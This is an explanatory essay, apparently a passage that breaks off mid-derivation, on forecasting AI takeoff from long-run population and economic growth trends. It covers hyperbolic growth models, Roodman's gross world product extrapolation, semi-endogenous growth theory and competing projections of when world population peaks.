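# Forecasting AI takeoff from growth trends and demographic change

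## What a takeoff forecast predicts, and where population is heading

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress, or economic growth that AI drives, becomes far faster. Some forecasters try to predict when one will happen by fitting a curve to a long series of figures for world population, world economic output or the abilities of AI systems, and extending the curve until it turns steep. The oldest forecasts of this kind used population, which for a long time grew faster the larger it became, but no longer does. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and demographers now expect population to peak within this century, perhaps within about thirty years. Forecasters disagree about whether that delays a takeoff, rules it out or makes no difference.

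### Three events that share two names

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, as y = 1/x does at x = 0. If a curve fitted to past growth goes to infinity in 2050, then 2050 is the date of its singularity. No population or economy can be infinite, so growth can't follow the curve all the way to that date. Forecasters take the date as a sign that the pattern of growth must change by about then, and they often call that change a "singularity" too.

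Explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, grows by more than 30 percent a year. That is roughly ten times the recent rate of about 3 percent. Growth can be explosive without output ever becoming infinite. For example, an economy could grow by 35 percent a year for a decade and then slow down.

AI progress could speed up sharply without affecting GWP, at least for a while. Suppose AI systems take over most of the work of designing and training their successors, and improvements that used to take a year begin to take a month. The change would show up in test results and in how much computing a given ability requires.

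Writers use "takeoff" both for the speed-up in AI and for the explosion in output, and the two could be years apart. If AI research sped up tenfold in 2030, the new systems could design a better chip factory in an afternoon, but builders would still need years to construct it and the power station that supplies it. Drug trials would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered. GWP might grow by 4 percent that year, and its growth rate might not pass 30 percent until 2038. Two forecasters who predict takeoff in 2030 and 2038 may therefore disagree only about what "takeoff" means. Output growth could also accelerate first. Robots no smarter than today's workers could push it past 30 percent without any speed-up in AI research, if factories made enough of them.

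### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows by g percent a year doubles in roughly 70/g years. At 1 percent that takes 70 years, and at 3 percent about 23. At 30 percent the rule gives 2.3 years, a little less than the true doubling time of 2.6 years. After ten years, an economy growing at 3 percent a year is about a third larger, while one growing at 30 percent is nearly fourteen times its original size.

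Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to size, so a population twice as large has twice the growth rate and its next doubling takes half the time. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and take 40 years to double for the first time.

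| Size | Exponential: year | Hyperbolic: year | Hyperbolic: growth rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25% |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 5% |
| 8 | 120 | 70 | 10% |
| 16 | 160 | 75 | 20% |
| 32 | 200 | 77.5 | 40% |
| Infinite | never | 80 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity grows at about 1.7 percent a year throughout. The hyperbolic one follows the formula 80/(80 − t), where t is the year. Each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before: 40 years, then 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. These times add up to 80 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times within 80 years.

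More generally, forecasters write the growth rate as a·y^b, where y is the size and a and b are constants estimated from data. The table uses b = 1. When b = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential and never reaches a singularity, even at 30 percent a year. With any b above zero, however small, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve has a singularity.

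In the table, the hyperbolic quantity's growth passes 30 percent a year only about four years before its singularity, so on a curve like this it makes little practical difference which of the two events a forecaster tries to date. The exponential and hyperbolic curves also look much alike early on. In year 20 the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic one is 1.33, a gap that poor data could easily hide. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs a record of several doublings, which for population or output means centuries at least. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to such a record of world population, shortly before growth stopped following that pattern.

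### Why population growth slowed

World population grew by about 0.5 percent a year on average in the nineteenth century and by a little over 2 percent a year at its peak in the 1960s, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The doubling time therefore fell from about 140 years to 35. Growth has slowed ever since. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, using United Nations data, puts world population at 8.25 billion in October 2025, up 0.8 percent in a year. At that rate the population would take 87 years to double, and the rate is still falling.

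The cause is the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates as societies grow richer. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes it in stages. Deaths fall first, especially among infants and children, while families stay large, so population growth speeds up. Then families shrink too, though births still outnumber deaths by a wide margin. Finally, births and deaths return to balance at a low level, and population levels off or declines. This last stage makes it harder to extend a growth curve, because population no longer rises as a society gets richer.

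Demographers compare a country's fertility, the average number of births per woman, with replacement fertility, the number that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. Replacement fertility is usually given as 2.1. It is slightly above two because women bear slightly more boys than girls and some girls die before they can have children. World fertility was above five in the 1960s, and the United Nations puts it at 2.25 for 2024.

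Population keeps growing after fertility falls to replacement, because past growth has left the world with many young people who have yet to have children. Even if each of them has a small family, together they will have a large number of children. Demographers call this effect momentum. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of the growth it expects up to 2054, or around 1.4 billion people, to momentum. This is why population can keep growing for another thirty years even if world fertility is already below replacement.

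### Two projections of the peak

The UN's central projection has world population peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in 2013. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN's 2019 edition projected that population would still be growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion, and the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086.

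In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think the UN's population forecast is still far too high. They estimate that global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate. In *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the journalist Aris (2026) reports that they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 and then fall, "first slowly, then fast". That peak is three decades earlier and 1.3 billion people lower than the UN's.

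Part of this disagreement is only about which fertility rate counts as replacement, and that choice doesn't change the number of people. A rate of 2.1 suits rich countries. *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think* (Pielke, 2025) explains that Fernández-Villaverde puts the world's replacement rate nearer 2.2, because more girls die young in poorer countries and selective abortion means that fewer are born in some of them. The UN's estimate of 2.25 for world fertility is only just above that. The choice of threshold also affects when the UN's projection falls below replacement. The UN projects that world fertility will reach 2.1 in the late 2040s, but [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* dates the fall below replacement to 2036, presumably because it uses a higher threshold.

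Aris reports from the paper that parents in 37 countries had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) also puts China's population 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. If the UN overestimates births now, its projections will also include too many mothers a generation later.

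Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also see no sign of the fertility decline levelling off. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950, splitting each country's fertility into a part shared with the rest of the world and a part specific to that country. The shared part peaked in 1978. The country-specific trend is falling in 219 countries and has flattened in none. The steepest falls are in low- and middle-income countries, which had kept the world average up.

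The UN, by contrast, assumes a modest recovery where fertility is very low. In countries whose populations have already peaked, its central projection has fertility rising gradually to 1.4 births per woman by 2100, about a quarter of a child more than if today's rates continued. The UN bases this on 39 countries where fertility fell below two and then rose for at least ten years. But annual fertility can rise even if women don't have more children over their lifetimes. When women postpone having children, the annual figure falls, and it recovers when the postponed births arrive. Counting the children that women born in the same years have over their whole lives avoids this problem. On that measure, Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that birth rates did not recover after falling low. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick likewise expect little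 more than a small rebound from the timing of births, though they add that AI could change this.

The UN's critics seem to have the better evidence on this point, but the rebound can't explain much of the gap between the two projections in the 2050s. Countries whose populations have already peaked had about 15 million births in 2024, and the UN expects 11 million in 2054. If the whole rebound were removed at once, a quarter of a child out of 1.4 per woman, these countries would have a little over 2 million fewer births a year, or about 70 million over thirty years. By then the two projections differ by more than half a billion people. Most of that difference probably comes from how fast families shrink in countries whose populations are still growing.

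Those are also the countries with the weakest records. A shortfall of 1.65 million births, or 9.3 percent, implies the UN had projected nearly 18 million births in the 37 countries, about an eighth of the world's total. The comparison is good evidence that the UN's projections have been too high where registration is reliable. It is much weaker evidence about Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose birth rates over the next thirty years will affect the date of the peak much more.

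The UN's low-fertility scenario also has an early peak, with population reaching 8.9 billion in 2053 and falling to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are in effect treating this scenario as the likely one. The UN thinks it unlikely and expects the peak between the mid-2060s and 2100. The UN's record deserves some respect, because the world reached eight billion people in November 2022, within a few months of the date the UN had projected in 1984, as [Re]Group points out.

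A new UN revision would help settle how far the recent drop in births changes the outlook, but none has appeared. Wood Mackenzie expected one in July 2026. According to [Re]Group, budget cuts have since delayed it until 2027, and in October the UN Population Division was still presenting the 2024 edition as its flagship report. For now, forecasts put the population peak roughly between the 2050s and the 2080s, and the recent figures point towards the early end.

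Forecasters draw four conclusions about takeoff from this history. Some hold that growth over the very long run has been hyperbolic and still points to a singularity this century. Others reply that the acceleration depended on a growing population, so progress will be slower with fewer people. A third group expects AI to do the work of the missing people and restart the acceleration. A fourth predicts the date of a takeoff from trends in AI itself, without using population or output.

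## The view that long-run growth points to a singularity this century

Forecasters who hold this view fit a hyperbolic curve to the long-run record and extend it to its singularity, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois used population data to calculate such a date. Economists later offered an explanation for the hyperbolic pattern. Extending the growth of economic output now gives a date in the 2040s.

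### Infinite population in 2026

Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food and space, so their numbers usually grow more slowly as they increase. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. A larger human population can cooperate on a larger scale against hunger and other dangers, so its growth rate might rise with its size. The team collected 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years and found the hyperbolic curve that came closest to them. They published the result in the journal *Science*:

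N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the power 0.99 is almost 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left until 2026.87. It gives 1.9 billion people with a hundred years left, 3.7 billion with fifty and 18 billion with ten. When no time is left, the formula divides by zero and population is infinite. The date 2026.87 is Friday 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's birthday according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was 5.5 years either way.

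The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The table compares the formula with actual population. The population figures come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1990 and are rounded modern estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
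| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

The population growth rate fell below the formula's rate by about 1980, more than ten years before population itself fell below the curve. Growth peaked in the 1960s, when it averaged 2.0 percent a year against the formula's 1.6 percent. The two rates were almost equal in the 1970s, at about 1.9 percent, and in the 1980s actual growth was 1.8 percent while the formula's was 2.4 percent. By then population was more than a tenth above the curve, so the curve took years to catch up. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the crossing at around 1993. The exact year depends on the population figures used, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994.

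The forecast looked accurate for some twenty years after the pattern behind it had stopped holding. IBTimes UK reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the truth than many demographers' projections. Anyone checking only the total population would have had little reason to doubt it.

Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't believe population would become infinite. They wanted societies to hold it steady, which they calculated would require roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The world birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, as part of a demographic transition that their equation left out.

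### Why more people could mean faster growth

Von Foerster's team had a curve and a loose idea about cooperation, and the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, such as a better plough, twice as many people will come up with twice as many inventions. Any number of farmers can copy a plough design without using it up, so each invention can help everybody. Better tools produce more food, which in a poor society lets more people survive, and some of them invent things too.

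Kremer turned this into equations. Let A be the level of technology and p the population, and suppose the amount of land is fixed. Output is then A·p^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Kremer takes α to be about two thirds. The argument has three steps:

1. Population grows until output per person is back at subsistence. With α at two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people, because the extra people add 2 percent to output and the technology adds the other 1 percent.
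2. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of potential inventors. If g measures how inventive each person is, the growth rate of A is g·p.
3. Population therefore grows at three times that rate, or 3g·p.

A population twice as large grows twice as fast, so growth is hyperbolic.

The same reasoning works for output or any other quantity Y that grows hyperbolically, at a rate of aY^B, where a and B are positive constants. Multiplying that rate by Y gives the change in Y itself:

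dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Kremer's simple model has B = 1, and von Foerster's formula has B = 1/0.99, or 1.01.

To find the date of the singularity, consider Y^(−B), which shrinks as Y grows. By the chain rule its rate of change is −B·Y^(−B−1) times dY/dt, which works out to −aB. This is a constant, so Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, and at that moment Y is infinite. With T years to go, Y^(−B) must equal aB·T. The growth rate aY^B is a divided by this quantity, and a cancels out:

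growth rate = 1 / (B × years remaining)

A forecaster who knows B and the current growth rate can therefore calculate the date directly.

Kremer's result can hold even if ideas get harder to find. In the simple version, each inventor improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each inventor instead adds a fixed amount, every new idea is a smaller percentage improvement than the last, and the population growth rate is proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p. B falls from 1 to 2/3, which delays the singularity but doesn't remove it. As long as extra output turns into extra people, the growing number of inventors more than makes up for the smaller improvement from each idea.

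Kremer tested the prediction against population estimates from a million years ago to 1990, and separately against regions that had no contact with one another. Over the whole period, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, which is close to the slope of von Foerster's curve. If that relationship still held, today's population of 8.25 billion would be growing by more than 4 percent a year instead of 0.8 percent.

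In Kremer's fuller model, population can't grow at unlimited speed, so technology eventually improves faster than new people arrive to share the gains, and income per person rises. Kremer assumes, in line with the evidence, that people have fewer children beyond a certain income. The acceleration therefore ends up slowing the population growth that drives it. For plausible values of the constants, the model settles into steady growth and has no singularity. A forecaster who still predicts one has to show that the feedback continues in some form that doesn't depend on births.

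### Moving the forecast to output

David Roodman took up the question in an essay and a technical paper at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He looked at gross world product instead of population. He thought output was a better measure of the world's capacity to innovate, since a richer world can pay for more research even if it has no more people. Output growth also hadn't slowed as much as population growth.

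Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes the case for this kind of extrapolation with Roodman's data. GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second only about 500. If the intervals keep shrinking this way, the rise from 3 to 30 percent should take a few decades.

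On a hyperbolic curve, each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before, so a rise that began soon after 1900 should have been complete by about 1960, but growth is still around 3 percent. Extrapolators reply that history is irregular and that a forecast shouldn't depend on two or three dates. This is why Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model that includes randomness.

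Roodman's data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The first figure assumes 4 million people living on $400 each, the income he takes as subsistence. From the year 1 onwards, he relied on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person. Where Maddison had no figure for a date before 1500, Roodman assumed that income had risen in step with population. For most of the 12,000 years, then, the series is population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person. Because the oldest figures are so uncertain, Roodman gave them about a third of the weight of the modern ones.

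In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of GWP = sY^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP, and sY^B is the hyperbolic part, with s in place of a. The constant δ allows for losses, as when machines wear out or people forget skills. The random shocks stand for plagues, wars, lucky inventions and everything else the equation leaves out. Their effects last. If a plague halves output, the smaller economy also grows more slowly afterwards, which delays all later growth.

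Roodman chose the constants that made the actual history most probable. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of GWP raises the hyperbolic part of growth by a little under half. With von Foerster's B of about 1, each doubling of GWP would double the hyperbolic part.

Roodman then used the fitted equation to run 10,000 simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, each with new random shocks and slightly different constants. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The timing of takeoff varied widely. In a smaller batch of twenty, described in his *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), one path had exploded by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. An observer in 10,000 BCE who knew the equation would have put the median date of infinite output at 1527 CE.

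Roodman also simulated 10,000 futures starting from the actual GWP of 2019. The median date for an explosion is 2047, and under the model an explosion is almost certain to happen eventually. The model also gives GWP growth an even chance of reaching 30 percent a year by 2043. The 95 percent range for the median date is 16 years either side of 2047. This range reflects the uncertainty in estimating the median from limited data, and it assumes the equation is correct.

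### Growth is already below the curve

Roodman's published figures for the smooth curve, without random shocks, put GWP at $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, a 61.4-fold increase. On a hyperbolic curve, output is proportional to the years remaining raised to the power −1/B, so cutting the years remaining to a tenth multiplies output by 10^(1/B). Since 61.4 is 10^1.79, 1/B is 1.79 and B is 0.56, in line with the fitted value.

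In 2020 the curve was 27 years from its singularity, so its growth rate that year was 1 / (0.56 × 27), or 6.6 percent, about twice the world economy's normal growth rate today. If B is 0.56 and growth is 3 percent, the singularity is about sixty years away, around 2080. The date depends heavily on whether one starts from the size of the economy, which was still near the curve in 2019, or from its growth rate, which was well below the curve's.

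Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year, while Roodman's smooth curve rose by about 5 percent a year. Actual output went from roughly 17 percent above the curve in 2000 to 7 percent below it in 2019. Von Foerster's forecast went wrong in the same way.

Roodman also refitted the model to different data, including the economist Brad DeLong's older series of world output (DeLong 1998). The table gives the median date for each fit.

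| Data used | Median date of singularity |
|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient output much lower | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient output much higher | 2043 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

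The projected date is much more sensitive to recent figures than to errors in the ancient ones. Multiplying or dividing the earliest figures by 2.7 moves it by only three or four years. With data up to 2000, the model gave 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data moved the date to 2047. If growth stays near 3 percent, further updates will probably keep moving it later. The date from population alone is more than a century later than the one from output, because the population series includes the slowdown since the 1960s.

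None of these dates is based on information about AI. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises against using the model to predict when transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on this scale) will arrive. Forecasts that draw on more relevant evidence should do better. The post still finds the model useful for countering the claim that such a change would be unprecedented. That seems fair, because the model is better evidence that growth can speed up a great deal than that it will do so in the 2040s.

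### Why constant growth is harder to explain

Besides citing the curve, Roodman argues that standard economic theory implies acceleration once output can buy technology. He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, the stock of every input grows by an amount equal to the economy's output.

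In the first generation every stock rises from 1 to 2. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation adds 4 to each stock, bringing each to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold, and would grow 49-fold in the next generation. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, and growth would have been exponential.

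The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow helped develop in the 1950s, avoids this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at constant rates regardless of output. The economy then settles into steady growth. Roodman objects that economists who use such a model have built the steady growth into their assumptions. In the long run a richer world does more research, so technology ought to respond to output like everything else.

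Solow's assumption fits the record in the United States, where output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Roodman accepts this, but he thinks economists have no explanation for it as simple as the one for acceleration, so he finds it hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a pause in a much longer speed-up. Whether he is right depends largely on whether steady growth has a good explanation, and the decline in population growth is an obvious candidate.

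### What the infinity means

Roodman doesn't think output will become infinite. He follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The equation would stop applying because a factor it omits had become important.

The equation treats each innovation as spreading around the world instantly, but people take time to adopt new methods and build new factories. With these delays, output stays finite but could still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen.

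The equation also leaves out natural limits. Roodman explored these by adding a stock of natural resources to a simulation with several inputs. The stock renews itself by 0.1 percent a year, and economic activity depletes it. For thousands of simulated years, the economy is too small to deplete it much, so resources slowly accumulate, and takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than it would without them. Then output surges and consumes resources far faster than they can recover. The stock collapses, and output falls to almost nothing.

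Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since the simulated economy keeps using the same amount of resources per unit of output even as they run out, whereas real people could switch to other materials or cleaner energy. But the simulation does answer the common objection that every model of accelerating growth must be wrong because infinite output is impossible. Growth accelerates in this model, but output never reaches infinity. Roodman concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could surge, collapse, or do first one and then the other.

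His simulations with several inputs also have a weakness in how they model population. They include a mild fall in fertility, as better technology reduces the share of output that goes into raising children, but output grows so quickly that population still explodes. Actual population is heading for a peak while output continues to rise, so a model in which more output always eventually leads to more people no longer describes the world. The acceleration can resume only if output can be spent on something else that does the work of people.

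## The view that slower population growth means slower progress

If a growing population drove the long acceleration, it should have ended when richer people began to have smaller families, and many growth economists think it did. They think growth has been steady since then because a rising number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. They expect progress to slow, and perhaps almost stop, when there are fewer people to do research.

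### Steady growth since the late nineteenth century

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, after inflation. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) plots it on a scale where constant growth makes a straight line, and a straight line fits the data very well. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor all arrived during those years, and none of them permanently raised the growth rate. Jones suggests that it may take a major new technology every few decades just to keep growth at 2 percent. Davidson points out that growth has been less steady in England and Western Europe.

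Davidson explains the missing acceleration by arguing that people stopped being what economists call an accumulable input, one whose stock grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy builds more of them. People were too for most of history, and Kremer's cycle of ideas, output and people, which Davidson calls the ideas feedback loop, depended on this. The demographic transition broke the loop in the leading economies from about 1880, because higher output no longer led to more people, though it still paid for machines and schooling.

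Machines alone couldn't keep growth accelerating. On the usual assumption that 1 percent more machinery adds about a third of a percent to output, doubling all the machines in an economy without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent. Davidson finds that, for realistic values, more machines and better technology together are too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research.

World output kept accelerating for longer than income in the leading economies because population growth was still speeding up in poorer countries. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the end of that population boom had cancelled the singularity in about 1960. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. For thousands of years the doubling time shrank along a path that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. It stopped shrinking around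 1960, just as population stopped growing hyperbolically. In Alexander's account of the Industrial Revolution, machines only partly made up for missing people, because a tractor could do the work of many farmhands but couldn't come up with new inventions.

The break in Alexander's graph looks sharper than it should because the horizontal axis counts the years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads the latest points far apart. One reader redrew it with 2050 or 2100 as the end date and found that a straight line then passed close to nearly all the points. On that reading, the singularity would still happen, but later. But like Roodman's end date, the new one would keep moving back if growth continued near 3 percent. The timing also supports Alexander's view, since output stopped accelerating when population did.

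### More researchers and harder ideas

A broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it then stayed so close to 2 percent. In the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers should therefore have meant twice the growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that this didn't fit the record of the industrialised economies, and he proposed a modified version. In its simplest form it is

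growth rate of technology = d × N^L × A^(−b)

N is research effort, measured by the number of researchers, and A is the level of technology. The constant d measures how productive research is. L accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If L is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if L is 0.75, it raises the rate by only 68 percent. The constant b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When b is zero, they don't get harder to find, as in Romer's model. When b is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve, as in Kremer's second version, where each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology.

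For growth to be steady, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so N^L and A^b must grow at the same rate. N^L grows L times as fast as the number of researchers, and A^b grows b times as fast as technology. Technology must therefore grow at L/b times the growth rate of researchers. The share of people who do research can rise for a while, but it can't pass 100 percent. In the long run, then, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population:

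long-run growth = L × population growth / b

In this model, income per person grows at the same rate as technology because everyone can use the same ideas. If L is 1, b is 3 and population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by a third of a percent a year. If population is constant, technology keeps improving indefinitely, but more and more slowly.

This view is based on what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. In the model, progress comes from research, but the long-run rate of progress depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Better schools or larger research budgets raise income without permanently raising its growth rate.

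Roodman argued that steady growth lacks an explanation as simple as the one for acceleration. The semi-endogenous model is a good candidate, because it needs only a steadily growing population to produce steady growth. Most rival models produce steady growth only if one of their constants has exactly the right value, and the slightest change sends growth towards zero or infinity. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times. If so, the steadiness is temporary, because population growth is slowing.

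### How much harder ideas have become

Economists can measure whether ideas get harder to find by comparing research effort with the progress it produces. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for the US economy and for a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

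These figures give an estimate of b in the model. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, while research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling roughly every decade. If L is 1, steady growth requires b to be 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of chip density therefore makes the next one only about 15 percent harder. The total increase in effort was large because chip density doubled about twenty times, and 1.15 to the twentieth power is roughly 16.

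*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) puts b at about 3 for the whole US economy, so each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard. For corn and soybeans, b is 6 or 7. *The great productivity stagnation*, a column by the economics journalist David Warsh, quotes the team's summary that research productivity in the US economy halves every 13 years. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

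Some economists explain these figures without assuming that ideas get harder to find. As an economy grows, firms create more products, so research spreads over more product lines and each line gets no more of it than before. Pietro Peretto's 2020 model of this kind produces steady growth without a growing population. Bloom and colleagues designed their study partly to test this explanation, so they looked at single products and firms as well as whole economies. They found that research productivity was falling for products and firms too. Davidson adds that Peretto's model implies the number of firms should grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated.

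However, if b was also 3 in the past, Kremer's account does not explain why population growth accelerated. In that account, a 1 percent improvement in technology supported 3 percent more people. With b at 3, the same improvement would also have made further progress 3 percent harder. The two effects would have cancelled out, and population would have grown at a constant rate. Either ideas were easier to find in earlier centuries than the modern figures suggest, or something besides the number of people was speeding up progress. The modern value of b is therefore a better guide to the coming century than to the past ten thousand years.

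### Why growth has not already fallen further

The formula seems to predict too little growth. With b at 3 and population growing by 1 percent a year, income per person should grow by about 0.3 percent a year, yet it has grown by 2 percent. Jones replies that the formula describes long-run growth, which the economy hasn't reached yet. He divides US growth since the 1950s into five parts, four of which can't continue indefinitely.

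| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A rising share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100 percent |
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| Better use of workers and resources | 0.3 | Once everything is in its best use, no gain is left |
| A rising share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100 percent |
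| Population growth | 0.3 | Continues only while population grows |

Schooling is the clearest example. Over the twentieth century, the average American worker gained nearly a year of education per decade, and each decade's gain raised output by about 5 percent. Graduation rates have been roughly flat since the 1990s. The third row reflects changes such as the opening of the professions. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010.

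Jones calls these numbers a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 0.3 points for population are the model's prediction for a labour force growing at 1 percent a year, not a separate measurement, so the table can't prove that population matters this much. It does show that growth of 2 percent is compatible with a much lower long-run rate, because the temporary sources have been large enough to make up the difference.

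When they run out, growth could fall quickly. Suppose an economy is growing at 2 percent and its long-run rate is 1 percent. If the share of people doing research stops rising and b is 3, growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in about 14 years. With the value of b for computer chips, the same fall would take two centuries.

There are signs that the slowdown has started. Economists measure technology indirectly, through total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't account for. In the American private sector it grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022, according to Jones. In manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, its growth fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) reports that output per hour worked grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly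 half its rate in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

Growth in research employment slowed at about the same time. The annual rate fell from 3.2 to 2.1 percent in the United States after 2002, from 3.7 to 3.1 percent in the European Union and from 3.3 to 0.5 percent in Japan. This fits the theory, but American productivity growth seems to have dropped too suddenly for a gradual change in the number of researchers to be the whole cause.

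Research effort could also keep growing for decades after population peaks. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently few people in either country had the chance to do advanced research. Women were only 12 percent of American inventors in 2020, up from 4 percent in 1976. Drawing on this unused talent would only postpone the slowdown, because the share of people doing research can't rise forever.

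### A ceiling on technology

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that if the population shrinks, rather than just growing more slowly, technology in the semi-endogenous model approaches a ceiling. Income per person stops rising while the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

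To find the ceiling, it helps to follow A^b instead of A. A^b grows b times as fast as technology, at a rate of b × d × N^L × A^(−b). Multiplying this rate by A^b gives the yearly increase:

yearly increase in A^b = b × d × N^L

A has dropped out, so the increase depends only on the number of researchers. If technology is growing at a rate g today, this year's increase equals b × g times the current value of A^b. If the number of researchers then falls at a constant rate, each year's increase is smaller than the last by L times the rate of decline. Amounts that shrink at a constant rate add up to a finite total, equal to the first amount divided by the rate at which they shrink. Over all future time, A^b therefore rises by b × g / (L × decline rate) times its current value. Taking the b-th root turns this back into technology:

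ceiling = (1 + b × g / (L × decline rate))^(1/b) × today's level

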